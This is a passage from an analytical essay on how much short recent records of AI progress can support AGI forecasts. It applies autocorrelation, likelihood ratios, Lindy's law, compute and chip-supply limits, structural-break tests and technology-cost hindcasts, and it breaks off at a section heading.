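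The average of a series with a fixed mean behaves similarly. The encyclopedia article *Time Series* explains that autocorrelation typically rises as the interval between observations gets shorter. If readings a year apart have a correlation of 0.8, readings a month apart have one of about 0.98. Five yearly readings then count as 1.38 independent observations, and sixty monthly readings over the same period count as 1.40. Perron and Shiller's *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* examined tests that distinguish a random walk from a series that returns to its average. The power of these tests also depended more on the span of the data than on the number of observations.

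Extra measurements do help estimate other quantities, such as how erratic progress is. If the changes are independent, sixty monthly changes determine their variance to within about 18%, compared with 63% for five yearly changes. Extra measurements also average out errors specific to one test or one model, but not errors shared by all models tested on the same tasks. And with monthly measurements, a jump in March will show up in April instead of at the end of the year.

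### One regime, one observation of persistence

The objection is strongest when it concerns how long the trend will last. To estimate that, a forecaster needs several similar trends that have ended. The recent record contains one trend, which has not ended, so it counts as a single incomplete case no matter how many models researchers have measured.

One incomplete case still provides some evidence. Suppose one forecaster thinks the current regime has a 5% chance of ending in any year, and another thinks the chance is 20%. If the regime began in 2019, it has lasted seven years. The first forecaster would have given that a 70% chance (0.95 to the seventh power) and the second 21%, so the likelihood ratio is 3.3 in favour of the first. The first gives the regime a 60% chance of lasting ten more years, and the second gives it 11%. Measuring more models from those seven years would change the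 ratio only if the measurements showed that the trend had already begun to bend.

The ratio depends heavily on when the regime began. If it began in 2012, when the current boom in neural networks took off, it is fourteen years old and the ratio rises to 11. If the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 marks a new regime, that regime is two years old and the ratio falls to 1.4. A forecaster who extrapolates the faster rate because it is a new regime therefore has almost no evidence from the AI record that it will last. Treating the years since 2012 as a single regime provides more evidence of persistence, but the forecaster must then explain which rate has persisted.

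The long record contains more cases, but still only a few. Mueller and Watson (2006), in *Testing Models of Low-Frequency Variability*, summarise the slow movements of a series with a few averages weighted by slow waves. If each wave fits a whole number of half-cycles into the record, seventy years provide seven averages for movements with a period of twenty years or more, and fifteen years provide one. Measuring AI systems daily would not increase either number. Seven is a small sample from which to estimate how long booms last, and the data from the 1960s and 1970s describe a field with very different computers and budgets.

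Both the objector who expects the present regime to end soon and the forecaster who expects it to continue therefore need evidence from elsewhere. Other technologies can provide it, because each one that improved quickly for a while adds a separate example of how long such a trend lasted.

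## When a few observations outweigh many

Fifteen recent years of AI progress may be worth only two or three independent observations, but how far they should move a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which also reflects how differently the rival hypotheses predict each observation. One X-ray of a snapped bone, for example, is enough for a doctor to set it. Defenders of the recent record can argue that fast AI progress is similarly strong evidence.

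### Two hypotheses about growth

Suppose that on one hypothesis AI capability grows by an average of μ₀ a year, and on a rival hypothesis it grows by a larger average, μ₁. On both, single years scatter around the average in a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

In a normal distribution with average μ, the probability of seeing growth close to x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster hypothesis is therefore

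[(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²]/2σ²

When x falls exactly on the faster average, this equals d²/2. The logarithms for independent years add up, so n years that average μ₁ give

likelihood ratio = exp(n·d²/2)

If the years are correlated, their average is less precise, and n becomes the effective sample size.

The table shows where a forecaster ends up after starting with odds of 99 to 1 against the faster hypothesis, a prior of 1%.

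| Gap between the hypotheses (d) | 1 observation | 2 observations | 5 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 11% | 60% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 36% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 48% | 98.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At d = 1, the sample-size objection holds. Ten independent years would raise the forecast to 60%, but if those years are worth only two observations, it stays under 3%. At d = 3, two observations raise it to about 99%. Because the formula squares d, doubling d has the same effect as quadrupling the number of observations. When d is large, a forecaster can therefore treat recent years as highly correlated and still find their record convincing.

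In Farmer and Lafond's series of transistor prices, the average yearly fall is 2.1 standard deviations from no change, so d is 2.1. Five of those years are worth about 2.9 independent observations. If they had averaged the same as the whole series, they would have favoured the true rate over no decline by about 540 to 1. A forecaster who had given the decline a 1% chance beforehand would then have given it an 85% chance.

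### Knowing the noise

These results depend above all on knowing σ. If the true scatter is twice what the forecaster assumed, a gap of 3 standard deviations is really a gap of 1.5, and two observations raise the forecast to 9% instead of 99%.

The problem is worse when the forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same few years, because two observations can lie close together by luck. Suppose that beforehand every order of magnitude for σ is equally plausible. Averaging over these possibilities changes the likelihood ratio for n independent observations to

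(1 + n·d²/(n − 1))^(n/2)

where d now uses the standard deviation estimated from the data. For two observations at d = 3 the ratio is 19, compared with about 8,100 when the noise is known, and the forecast reaches only 16%. For ten observations at d = 1, the ratio falls less steeply, from 148 to 42, and the forecast from 60% to 30%. Correlation does further damage, because it makes the scatter look smaller than it is.

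A handful of observations can therefore outweigh a strong prior only if other data already show how much yearly progress varies. Those data have to come from earlier decades of AI or from other technologies. So anyone who answers the objection this way needs a long record of some kind, even though they give most weight to the recent one.

The calculation also assumes that the average of the data exactly equals the faster average. If the average of two observations is half a standard deviation short, the forecast at d = 3 with known noise is 80%. The average would fall at least that far short about one time in four even if the faster hypothesis were true. The forecaster must also choose both averages before looking at the data, because anyone who chooses the faster one afterwards can set it to match the data.

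### From fast progress to AGI

Data can favour fast growth by an enormous ratio but favour AGI by a much smaller one. A forecaster who starts with a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 needs evidence that favours AGI by 37 to 1 to reach 50%. Suppose recent progress was certain to be fast if AGI arrives in that decade, and had a one-in-five chance of being fast if it doesn't. Data showing fast progress, however clear, would then favour AGI by at most 5 to 1, which would raise the forecast to 12%.

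A ratio of 37 requires that fast progress had only a 1 in 37 chance of happening if AGI does not arrive by 2036. That seems too low to anyone who thinks AI could improve quickly for a decade or two and then stall, or could keep improving quickly and still not reach AGI by then. The ratio therefore depends on how many such scenarios the forecaster considers plausible, and more measurements of current models cannot settle that.

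### Two futures with the same past

The hypotheses that fast progress will continue and that it is about to stall predict the progress of the last fifteen years about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, however many observations there are. The ratio may not be exactly 1, because a stall might begin gradually and have already slowed progress slightly, but curves with very different futures can fit the same data about equally well.

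For example, a forecaster might start with a 1% chance that progress is fast and believe that half of all fast trends stall within ten years. Two observations at d = 3 raise the chance that progress is fast to 99%. The chance that it is fast and will stay fast for ten more years rises only to 49%, and a hundred more such observations could not raise it above 50%.

The trend's survival so far is evidence about its durability, as the comparison between a 5% and a 20% yearly chance of ending showed. But a trend that will end in 2028 and one that will end in 2048 would both have survived until now. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives the general formula. Let Q(T) be the chance, judged in advance, that a process lasts at least T years. Once it has reached age a, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is

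Q(a + s)/Q(a)

Observing a process's age, a, rules out total durations shorter than a and leaves the relative probabilities of all longer ones unchanged. So without other information about the process, a forecast of how much longer it will last comes entirely from the prior.

This limits the second reply to questions about the current rate of progress. A forecast of AGI in the 2030s also requires a prior on how long the trend will last, which forecasters have tried to get from the trend's age and its causes.

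### Lindy's law

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses a trend's age to make a default forecast, which it calls Lindy's law. Its example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since the last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, a visitor would be very lucky to have arrived in the hour before the next eruption. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption within the hour is likely.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned the same way at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Assuming there was nothing special about the date of his visit, he gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

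The 22% chance that the seven-year AI trend ends within two years comes from a version of the rule in which the median remaining life equals the age. But the essay introduces the rule with the claim that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the average and the median cannot both equal the age. If the median does, the average is infinite. If the average does, a trend of age a lasts at least t more years with probability (a/(a + t))², the square of the probability in the median version. The seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years.

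The table gives both versions for several starting dates. The record in the last row is the absence of AGI, so it ends when AGI arrives.

| Record | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years (median version) | Ends within two years (average version) | Lasts ten more years (median version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 17% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 41% |
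| AI progress since 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% | 58% |
| No AGI since 1956 | 70 years | 2.8% | 5.5% | 87.5% |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2012 almost halves the chance of an early end, even though it changes nothing about AI in 2026. A forecaster could reasonably choose either date, since neural networks began winning image recognition competitions around 2012 and developers began scaling up large language models around 2019.

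The last row gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving within ten years, almost the same as the 12% from Laplace's rule, so Davidson's criticism of that rule applies here too.

The rule can contradict itself when applied to both records. Suppose the trend since 2019 would produce AGI if it ran for ten more years. The rule gives it a 41% chance of running that long, so AGI within ten years must be at least 41% likely. But when applied to the seventy years without AGI, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years. The two results are compatible only if the trend would need at least 22 more years (the square root of 7 × 70) to reach AGI. Anyone who expects it to need less time must choose which record to use, without guidance from the rule.

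### When age is a good guide

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) tested Gott's version of the rule on cases with known answers. The rule would give a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. If a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after thirty minutes and sees that it has run for twenty, exactly ten minutes remain, but the rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten remain.

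According to Caves, the mistake is to apply a statement about a whole population to one member of it. If we pick a moment at random and look at everything in progress, about half of those things will be in the first half of their lives, whatever their lifespans are. But we can't infer from this how long a thing of known age will last. To make the point, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

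Ord describes the same gap between being right on average and being accurate. If we guess every year of each person's life that their remaining life equals their current age, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low, but most will be far off. This makes Gott's successful predictions less impressive. He predicted that each of the 44 plays running in New York one day in 1993 would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already had. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range. For the seven-year AI trend, the same range runs from about two months to 273 years.

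Neither Caves nor Ord rejects the rule completely. Caves accepts it when nothing about the process suggests a typical duration. Ord derives it from less extreme ignorance, in which the process has a constant but unknown yearly chance of ending and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally plausible. The rule then holds approximately for old enough processes. Each year of survival makes the high values less plausible, so the expected remaining life grows even though the process itself hasn't become sturdier. A weaker form of the result holds if the chance of ending rises as a power of age, but not if it rises exponentially, as it does for ageing humans.

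The Lindy estimate is a reasonable default if we know only that AI has been improving quickly since 2019, but a poor one once we know that the inputs to that progress have been growing exponentially. A resource that must triple every year can go from abundant to scarce in a few years, so a long run of growth may be a sign that the limit is near.

### How long the inputs can grow

The shared causes that make recent years count as few observations also let us forecast whether progress will continue, because we can estimate how long computing power, investment and research effort can keep growing. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026) does this and concludes that the current growth can last until at least 2028 but not much beyond 2030.

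At first, other constraints limit AI training more than money does. The largest technology companies are already building data centres that, in 2028, could train a model with a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. Leading AI products earn about $100 billion a year, and this revenue has more than tripled annually. If it keeps growing at that rate for a few more years, the companies could perhaps afford the increase.

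Chip production is harder to expand. TSMC in Taiwan makes all the leading AI chips. Output of these chips could grow faster than TSMC's factories because AI took over capacity previously used for mobile phones, but AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

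From 2029, ASML might only be able to supply enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), whereas it currently triples every year. A hundredfold increase takes a little over four years at the current rate and would take more than eleven at 50%. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

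Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. Even if chip sales stay at their present level, AI will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would raise that to 40% or more. Companies could pay two or three times the usual price for power because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but power plants take years to build.

Research staff are the other main input. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. New discoveries get harder to make, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. 80,000 Hours suggests that their number may have to double every one to three years, which would multiply it by 10 to 1,000 over a decade. It also expects this growth to slow in the early 2030s, and if growth in computing power slows too, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years.

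Lindy's law gives the trend since 2019 a 22% chance of ending by 2028, a 24% chance of ending in the following four years and a 54% chance of ending later. If 80,000 Hours is right about these limits, the trend is less likely than that to end before 2028 and much more likely to slow between 2028 and 2032, unless AI systems have by then become good enough to do the research themselves or to pay for further growth. The article puts roughly 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on this happening somewhat later but before 2036, and 30% on other outcomes. It adds that these figures can easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

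Evidence about factories and power plants has an advantage over more test scores because it gives new information about whether progress will continue, even to someone who counts all recent models as one observation. For example, the number of lithography machines that ASML can build does not depend on how well the latest model performs.

But known limits can be easier to overcome than they look. In 2024, many people thought AI progress was stalling because larger training runs on internet text were bringing smaller gains. Developers then found that they could train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. This also eased the expected shortage of training data, because the models could generate worked solutions for their successors to learn from. 80,000 Hours observes that a similar new source of progress has appeared every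 year or two. A shortage of lithography machines would be harder to get around than a shortage of text, but higher revenue could pay for more factories, since TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on plant and equipment in the last five years.

Projections of chips and staff also leave out risks such as a war over Taiwan, a recession or strict regulation, any of which could end the trend well before 2028.

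Estimates of inputs are also a weak guide to what AI systems will be able to do. The 80,000 Hours article's author, who had followed the growth of computing power closely, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. By September 2026, a model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. The forecast was more than three years too slow, although the inputs had grown roughly as expected. To predict a date for AGI from another hundredfold increase in computing power, a forecaster has to assume that the recent relationship between inputs and capability will continue, and the evidence for that comes from the same few years.

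## The cost of keeping old data after a change in the trend

A forecaster who thinks the recent years are too few can add older ones. The third reply to the sample-size objection is that adding them makes the forecast worse if the process behind progress has since changed. Suppose a commuter timed 55 trips of about 40 minutes before a bypass opened and 15 of about 25 minutes afterward. The average of all 70 is 37 minutes, which is a poor forecast of tomorrow's trip even though it uses almost five times as much data as the average of the last 15.

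Old data reduce the random error of an average. If the average has moved, they also add a systematic error, which statisticians call bias.

### When to drop the old data

Suppose there are n₀ old observations and n₁ new ones, all independent and with the same standard deviation σ, and that the average shifted by Δ between the two periods. The forecaster wants to know the new average. An estimate from the new data alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n₁. Using all the data lowers the random part to σ²/(n₀ + n₁), but a share n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of the observations come from the old average and pull the estimate towards it. The expected squared error is then

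σ²/(n₀ + n₁) + [n₀Δ/(n₀ + n₁)]²

Comparing the two errors and simplifying shows that dropping the old data is better when

|Δ|/σ > √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The right-hand side is also the standard error of the measured difference between the two averages, in units of σ. So old data are worth dropping when the true shift is larger than the typical error in measuring it.

For 55 old years and 15 new ones, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations if the years are independent. At an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.8, the two periods count as about 6.6 and 2.3 independent observations, and the threshold rises to 0.76. (An exact calculation, which also allows for the correlation between the last old years and the first new ones, gives 0.71.) The objector is right that autocorrelation raises the threshold, and here it more than doubles it, but a large shift still exceeds it. The average yearly fall in transistor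 prices was 2.1 standard deviations from no change, so a shift from stagnation to that trend would be nearly three times the higher threshold.

The table gives the typical error of each estimate at ρ = 0.8, in units of σ.

| True shift (Δ/σ) | 15 recent years only | All 70 years | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.52 | 0.62 |

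Dropping good data at most doubles the error here, from 0.33 to 0.65, whereas the error from keeping misleading data grows without limit as the shift in the trend gets larger.

The last column is for a weighted average of the other two estimates. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, worked out how much weight old and new observations should get. Here, the estimate from all the data gets a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the square of the ratio of the shift to the threshold. If the shift equals the threshold, each estimate gets half the weight. If the shift is three times the threshold, the estimate from all the data gets a tenth. The weighted average is never worse than either estimate alone if the forecaster knows the size of the shift.

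Researchers have no measurements of AI capability on a single scale going back to 1956, so estimating Δ/σ for the whole field requires judgement, as does choosing the start date in a prior for AGI.

### False alarms

A forecaster sees only the measured difference between the two averages, which can be large even without a shift. At ρ = 0.8, the average of fifteen years would then typically differ from the average of the previous 55 by 0.73 standard deviations. An analyst who assumes the years are independent expects a typical difference of 0.29 and, using the usual 5% test, reports a shift whenever the difference exceeds about twice that. When there has been no shift, this analyst would still report one 43% of the time.

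Searching for the date of the change produces further false alarms, because most records contain a run of good years. To keep false alarms at 5%, an analyst must require a measured shift of two standard errors if the date is fixed in advance, but about three after trying every date in the middle 70% of the record and picking the most statistically significant shift.

Even a real change may be too small to justify dropping the data before it. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) used simulations to find how large a break must be to justify this when the forecaster also has to estimate its date. The threshold is higher in that case, because a wrong date either keeps some old data or discards some new data. For a break about four-fifths of the way through the record, as with 55 old years and 15 new ones, the threshold rises by about a third,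 from 0.29 to 0.39 or from 0.76 to about 1.

Those figures refer to the true shift. The measured shift must be about 3.6 standard errors before a forecaster can conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that dropping the old years will help. That is 1.0 standard deviation if the years are independent, but 2.7 if ρ = 0.8. Even the transistor's shift of 2.1 would fall short of 2.7. The test also assumes a long record. In one of Boot and Pick's simulations, with 120 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring observations, it gave the wrong answer up to 12% of the time.

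The test suits a forecaster who will keep using the full record unless the data alone prove that it is misleading. A forecaster who has other reasons to expect a change can reasonably treat a smaller measured shift as enough reason to drop the old data. In AI, the growth of investment and computing power provides such reasons.

### Choosing a window

In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006), Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of choosing how much data to use. They simulated series of 100 or 200 observations, in which each value depended on the previous one and on a second variable. In most of the experiments, one of these relationships changed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They ran each experiment 5,000 times and measured the squared error of a forecast one step ahead.

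The table gives some results for 100 observations with a change after the 75th, the case closest to 55 old years and 15 new ones. Each figure is the squared error divided by the squared error from using all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The method in the last column averages the forecasts from every starting date that leaves at least ten observations, without looking for a break.

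| Change after observation 75 | Data after the true date | Data after the estimated date | Average over all starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small change in the second variable's effect | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large change in the second variable's effect | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Fourfold increase in scatter only | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

When the change was large, dropping the old data removed 60% of the squared error, even though the procedure placed the break at observation 62 on average instead of 75. When the change was small, its date was harder to find, and averaging over all starting dates worked better.

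Discarding old data can also make forecasts worse. In the last row, the relationships stayed the same and only the noise increased, but forecasts that discarded the data before an estimated break had 21% more squared error. Old data are especially valuable when the new data are noisier. So a forecaster who sees AI progress become more erratic has a reason to keep the data from earlier years, provided that the average pace has not changed much.

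AI forecasters can easily make separate forecasts from data starting in 1956, 2012 and 2019 and average them, instead of choosing one starting date. In these simulations, averaging captured much of the benefit when a relationship had changed and made forecasts 3% or 4% worse when none had.

Real economic data also show that many breaks are too small to matter. Boot and Pick tested 130 monthly American series, covering output, jobs, prices and financial markets from 1960 to 2015, and made each forecast from the latest ten years of data. With their simpler forecasting model, the standard test found a break in 22% of these windows, while their own test found one worth acting on in only 10%. Where at least one test found a break, using their test instead of the standard one reduced the squared error by about 5% on average. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) describes a similar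 finding by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, that allowing for breaks does little to improve forecasts even when the breaks are statistically significant.

The best window also varies with the subject. For monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of five to thirty years and found that ten to twenty worked best. For technology costs, longer windows have given better forecasts. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that breaks mattered in the vast majority, but no single method was consistently best. A forecaster therefore cannot rely on another field to decide how many years of AI data to use.

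### American productivity after 1995

Economists faced this choice with American labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by about 1.5% in the 1970s and by nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compiles the forecasts economists made at the time.

The acceleration began around 1995, but forecasts took years to reflect it. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, in line with the average of the previous 23 years. The table shows three sources' estimates of long-run growth, in per cent a year, published at the start of each year.

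| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

After five years of faster growth, all three had raised their estimates by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, mostly in the last of those years. Revisions to the official figures also affected the timing of these increases. The Council of Economic Advisers was similarly slow to recognize a slowdown. It started the 1970s with an estimate of 2.8% for the whole economy and took until 1979 to lower it to 1.5%.

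The shift in the 1990s was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth. With 22 slow years and independent observations, the old data should be dropped if the shift exceeds 0.74 standard deviations after two fast years, or 0.50 after five. Economists who knew the size of the shift should have discarded the slow years by 1997. But they had to estimate it from the same data, in which a shift of one standard deviation was only 1.4 standard errors after two years and 2 after five. Waiting until about 2000 was reasonable for anyone who relied on these figures alone. Even with data up to 2003, a test for a single break since 1948 gave a p-value (the chance of seeing evidence this strong if there had been no break) of about 10% for nonfarm businesses and 1% for all businesses.

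Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely matched what forecasters did. Each year, the rule moves the estimated trend 11.5% of the way towards that year's growth. The estimate therefore mixes old and new data, and the weight of every past year shrinks by 11.5% annually. After a permanent change, the rule closes 46% of the gap between the old and new trends in five years and about 70% in ten. The right speed is uncertain. Edge and colleagues also considered rates of 8% and 22%, which close 34% and 71% of the gap in five years.

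The fast growth lasted only about a decade. *Following the Trend* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella) finds that America's long-run economic growth declined significantly, probably starting before the 2008 recession, and that labour productivity was the main cause. The professional forecasters' highest estimate in the table, 2.6%, came in 2004, when the fast period was nearly over.

A simplified version of this history shows how both waiting for more data and assuming a change is permanent can lead to forecasting errors. Suppose productivity growth jumps from 1.5% to 3% a year, stays there for ten years and then returns to 1.5%. Five years after the jump, three forecasters project output per hour ten years ahead. One wants more data, keeps to 1.5% and is 7% too low. Another assumes the change is permanent, uses 3% and is 8% too high. The third uses the midpoint, 2.25%, and is almost exactly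 right.

The believer does worst at the end of the fast period, when a ten-year projection at 3%, based on ten years of data, ends up 16% too high. Each extra year makes the believer more confident in the current rate while also bringing the end of that rate closer. But someone who demands fifteen years of data before accepting any change would never use the right rate during the fast period.

The economic cost of slow learning is harder to judge than the forecast error. In a model by Edge and colleagues, a lasting rise in productivity growth sets off a long boom in employment and investment if people recognise it only gradually. If they recognise it immediately, interest rates rise, and employment and investment fall sharply at first. An early, accurate forecast could therefore have made the late 1990s look less prosperous.

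Estimates of a trend keep changing as later data arrive. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, tracked the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The office's early estimates of the underlying rate were 1.3% for 1999 and 1.2% for both 2008 and 2010. After revisions in 2021, the estimate for 1999 had about doubled, the one for 2008 had fallen below zero, and the one for 2010 had risen to about 3%. Goto and colleagues find that corrections to old data explain some of the changes in estimated trends, but that most come from what happened in later years. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues are more optimistic and say that their model can detect shifts promptly from the data available at the time.

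The rule for dropping old data is only for estimating the current average. A forecaster who uses it to discard data from the early decades of AI research still needs a separate forecast of how long the present trend will continue.

### Preparing for an improbable change

Squared error penalizes an overestimate and an equally large underestimate equally. This is convenient for comparing forecasts, but people who act on them often have more to lose in one direction. A pension fund that overestimates growth may be unable to pay its pensions, while one that underestimates it ends up with money to spare. If each percentage point of overestimate costs the fund four times as much as a point of underestimate, it should plan for a growth rate lower than its best guess, one it thinks actual growth has an 80% chance of exceeding.

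The same reasoning applies to a single event such as the arrival of AGI. If preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of the event is above C/L. Davidson's preferred inputs give a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036. Suppose an organisation could spend $1 million now to prevent a loss of $100 million if AGI arrives in that decade. It should prepare, because 2.6% is above the threshold of 1%, even though there is about a 97% chance that it will not need the preparation by 2036. But if the preparation would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 4%, and the organisation should not spend the money.

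None of this changes the 2.6%, because the size of a possible loss is not evidence that AGI is coming. A forecaster who reports 10% to be safe makes the organisation count the danger twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. By the same reasoning, the forecaster would have to report a lower number to a client for whom needless preparation is the greater risk, even though the evidence is the same.

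The 5% limit on false alarms also reflects a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed change. Someone who would lose far more by missing a change than by reacting to a false alarm can act on a measured shift of one standard error. The forecaster should still tell them that a shift of that size appears by chance about one time in three.

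## Tests of short-record forecasts on 53 technologies

Hindcasts of other technologies can test how well short records predict the future. In a hindcast, a forecaster extends a trend using only the data available at an earlier date, then compares the result with what happened. Farmer and Lafond ran thousands of hindcasts on cost records, mostly using six years of data at a time.

### The forecasting rule

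Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 of their 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and 39 chemicals and materials. In their random-walk model, each yearly change in the logarithm of cost is the drift plus a random shock.

Farmer and Lafond forecast τ years ahead by multiplying the average of the last m yearly changes by τ and adding the result to the latest value. The forecast therefore starts from the current cost, even if that is well above or below the earlier trend.

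Six years of data give five yearly changes (m = 5). The 53 records allow 8,212 forecasts if one is made from every possible starting year to every later year in the record. Of these, 6,391 extend at most twenty years ahead.

These forecasts are far from independent. Two forecasts made a year apart for the same technology share four of their five yearly changes. Technologies with long records also supply a disproportionate number of forecasts. American milk production, with 79 years of data, accounts for a third of the 8,212 forecasts and a fifth of the 6,391. To allow for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets of the same size and made the same forecasts on each. Their results were similar when they gave every technology equal weight and when they dropped a random half of the technologies.

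### Two sources of error

If the drift is constant and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly noise, is

mean squared error = ((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks. Each future year adds one, and more past data cannot reduce this part of the error. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is 1/m, and forecasting τ years ahead multiplies any error in it by τ. The drift's share of the squared error is τ/(τ + m), or two-thirds for a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes. When τ equals m, each source contributes half.

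The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) arises because the forecaster also has to estimate the noise. A few unusually calm years make the noise look small, so later errors look large in comparison.

The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 15 yearly changes | 60 yearly changes | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
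| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

For a ten-year forecast, using fifteen years of data instead of five reduces the typical error from 7.7 to 4.4. Using sixty years reduces it only to 3.5. Part of the first improvement comes from measuring the noise better. If the forecaster already knows the noise, the three errors are 5.5, 4.1 and 3.4, so the first ten extra years still help about twice as much as the next 45. The sample-size objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast from five years of data than against one from fifteen.

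### How the forecasts did

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, which makes the estimated drift less precise and makes future shocks cancel out less. Setting their autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63, which matches the observed errors, raises the typical ten-year error from 4.4 to 5.9 for forecasts based on fifteen yearly changes, and from 3.5 to 4.7 for those based on sixty.

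Because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, the match between the predicted and actual overall size of the errors is not an independent test. But that single value fit well at almost every forecast horizon from one to twenty years, and the errors had roughly the predicted distribution. The lower value of 0.25, averaged from the individual records, failed their tests, with p-values from 0.1% to about 1%. The forecast errors were thus larger than the correlations measured within each record would suggest. Occasional changes in the trend could explain some of this, since they are hard to detect in fifteen or twenty years of data.

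Farmer and Lafond see several clear trend breaks in their records. They did not model these breaks, but the forecast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". The growth of errors with forecast length supports this. If the drift kept changing, squared errors would grow faster than the formula allows, but they did not in forecasts of up to twenty years. However, when the drift is estimated from only five yearly changes, the formula already allows for a large error in that estimate, so this test could easily miss moderate shifts.

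Varying the amount of past data is a better check. Errors fell steadily as m rose from 4 to 16, about as fast as one would expect with a constant drift. If trends often changed within fifteen years, the older data would eventually have made forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to go beyond m = 16. Farmer and Lafond continued to m = 35, where only five remained, and saw the same general pattern.

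This supports the objector's preference for more data, but older data helped because the trends persisted, so people who extend the current trend can also cite this result.

Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to eleven years ahead. There was some evidence of bias beyond eleven years, but it came from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies.

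Farmer and Lafond also used the method to forecast the price of solar panels. The price had fallen by about 10% a year over the 33 years to 2013, and they estimated about a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. With the same drift and noise, their formula gives a chance of 16% from five yearly changes, 8% from fifteen, and 2% from unlimited data. A forecaster with only six years of prices should therefore have been less confident, but should still have given an 84% chance to a lower price in 2030.

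### Five fast technologies

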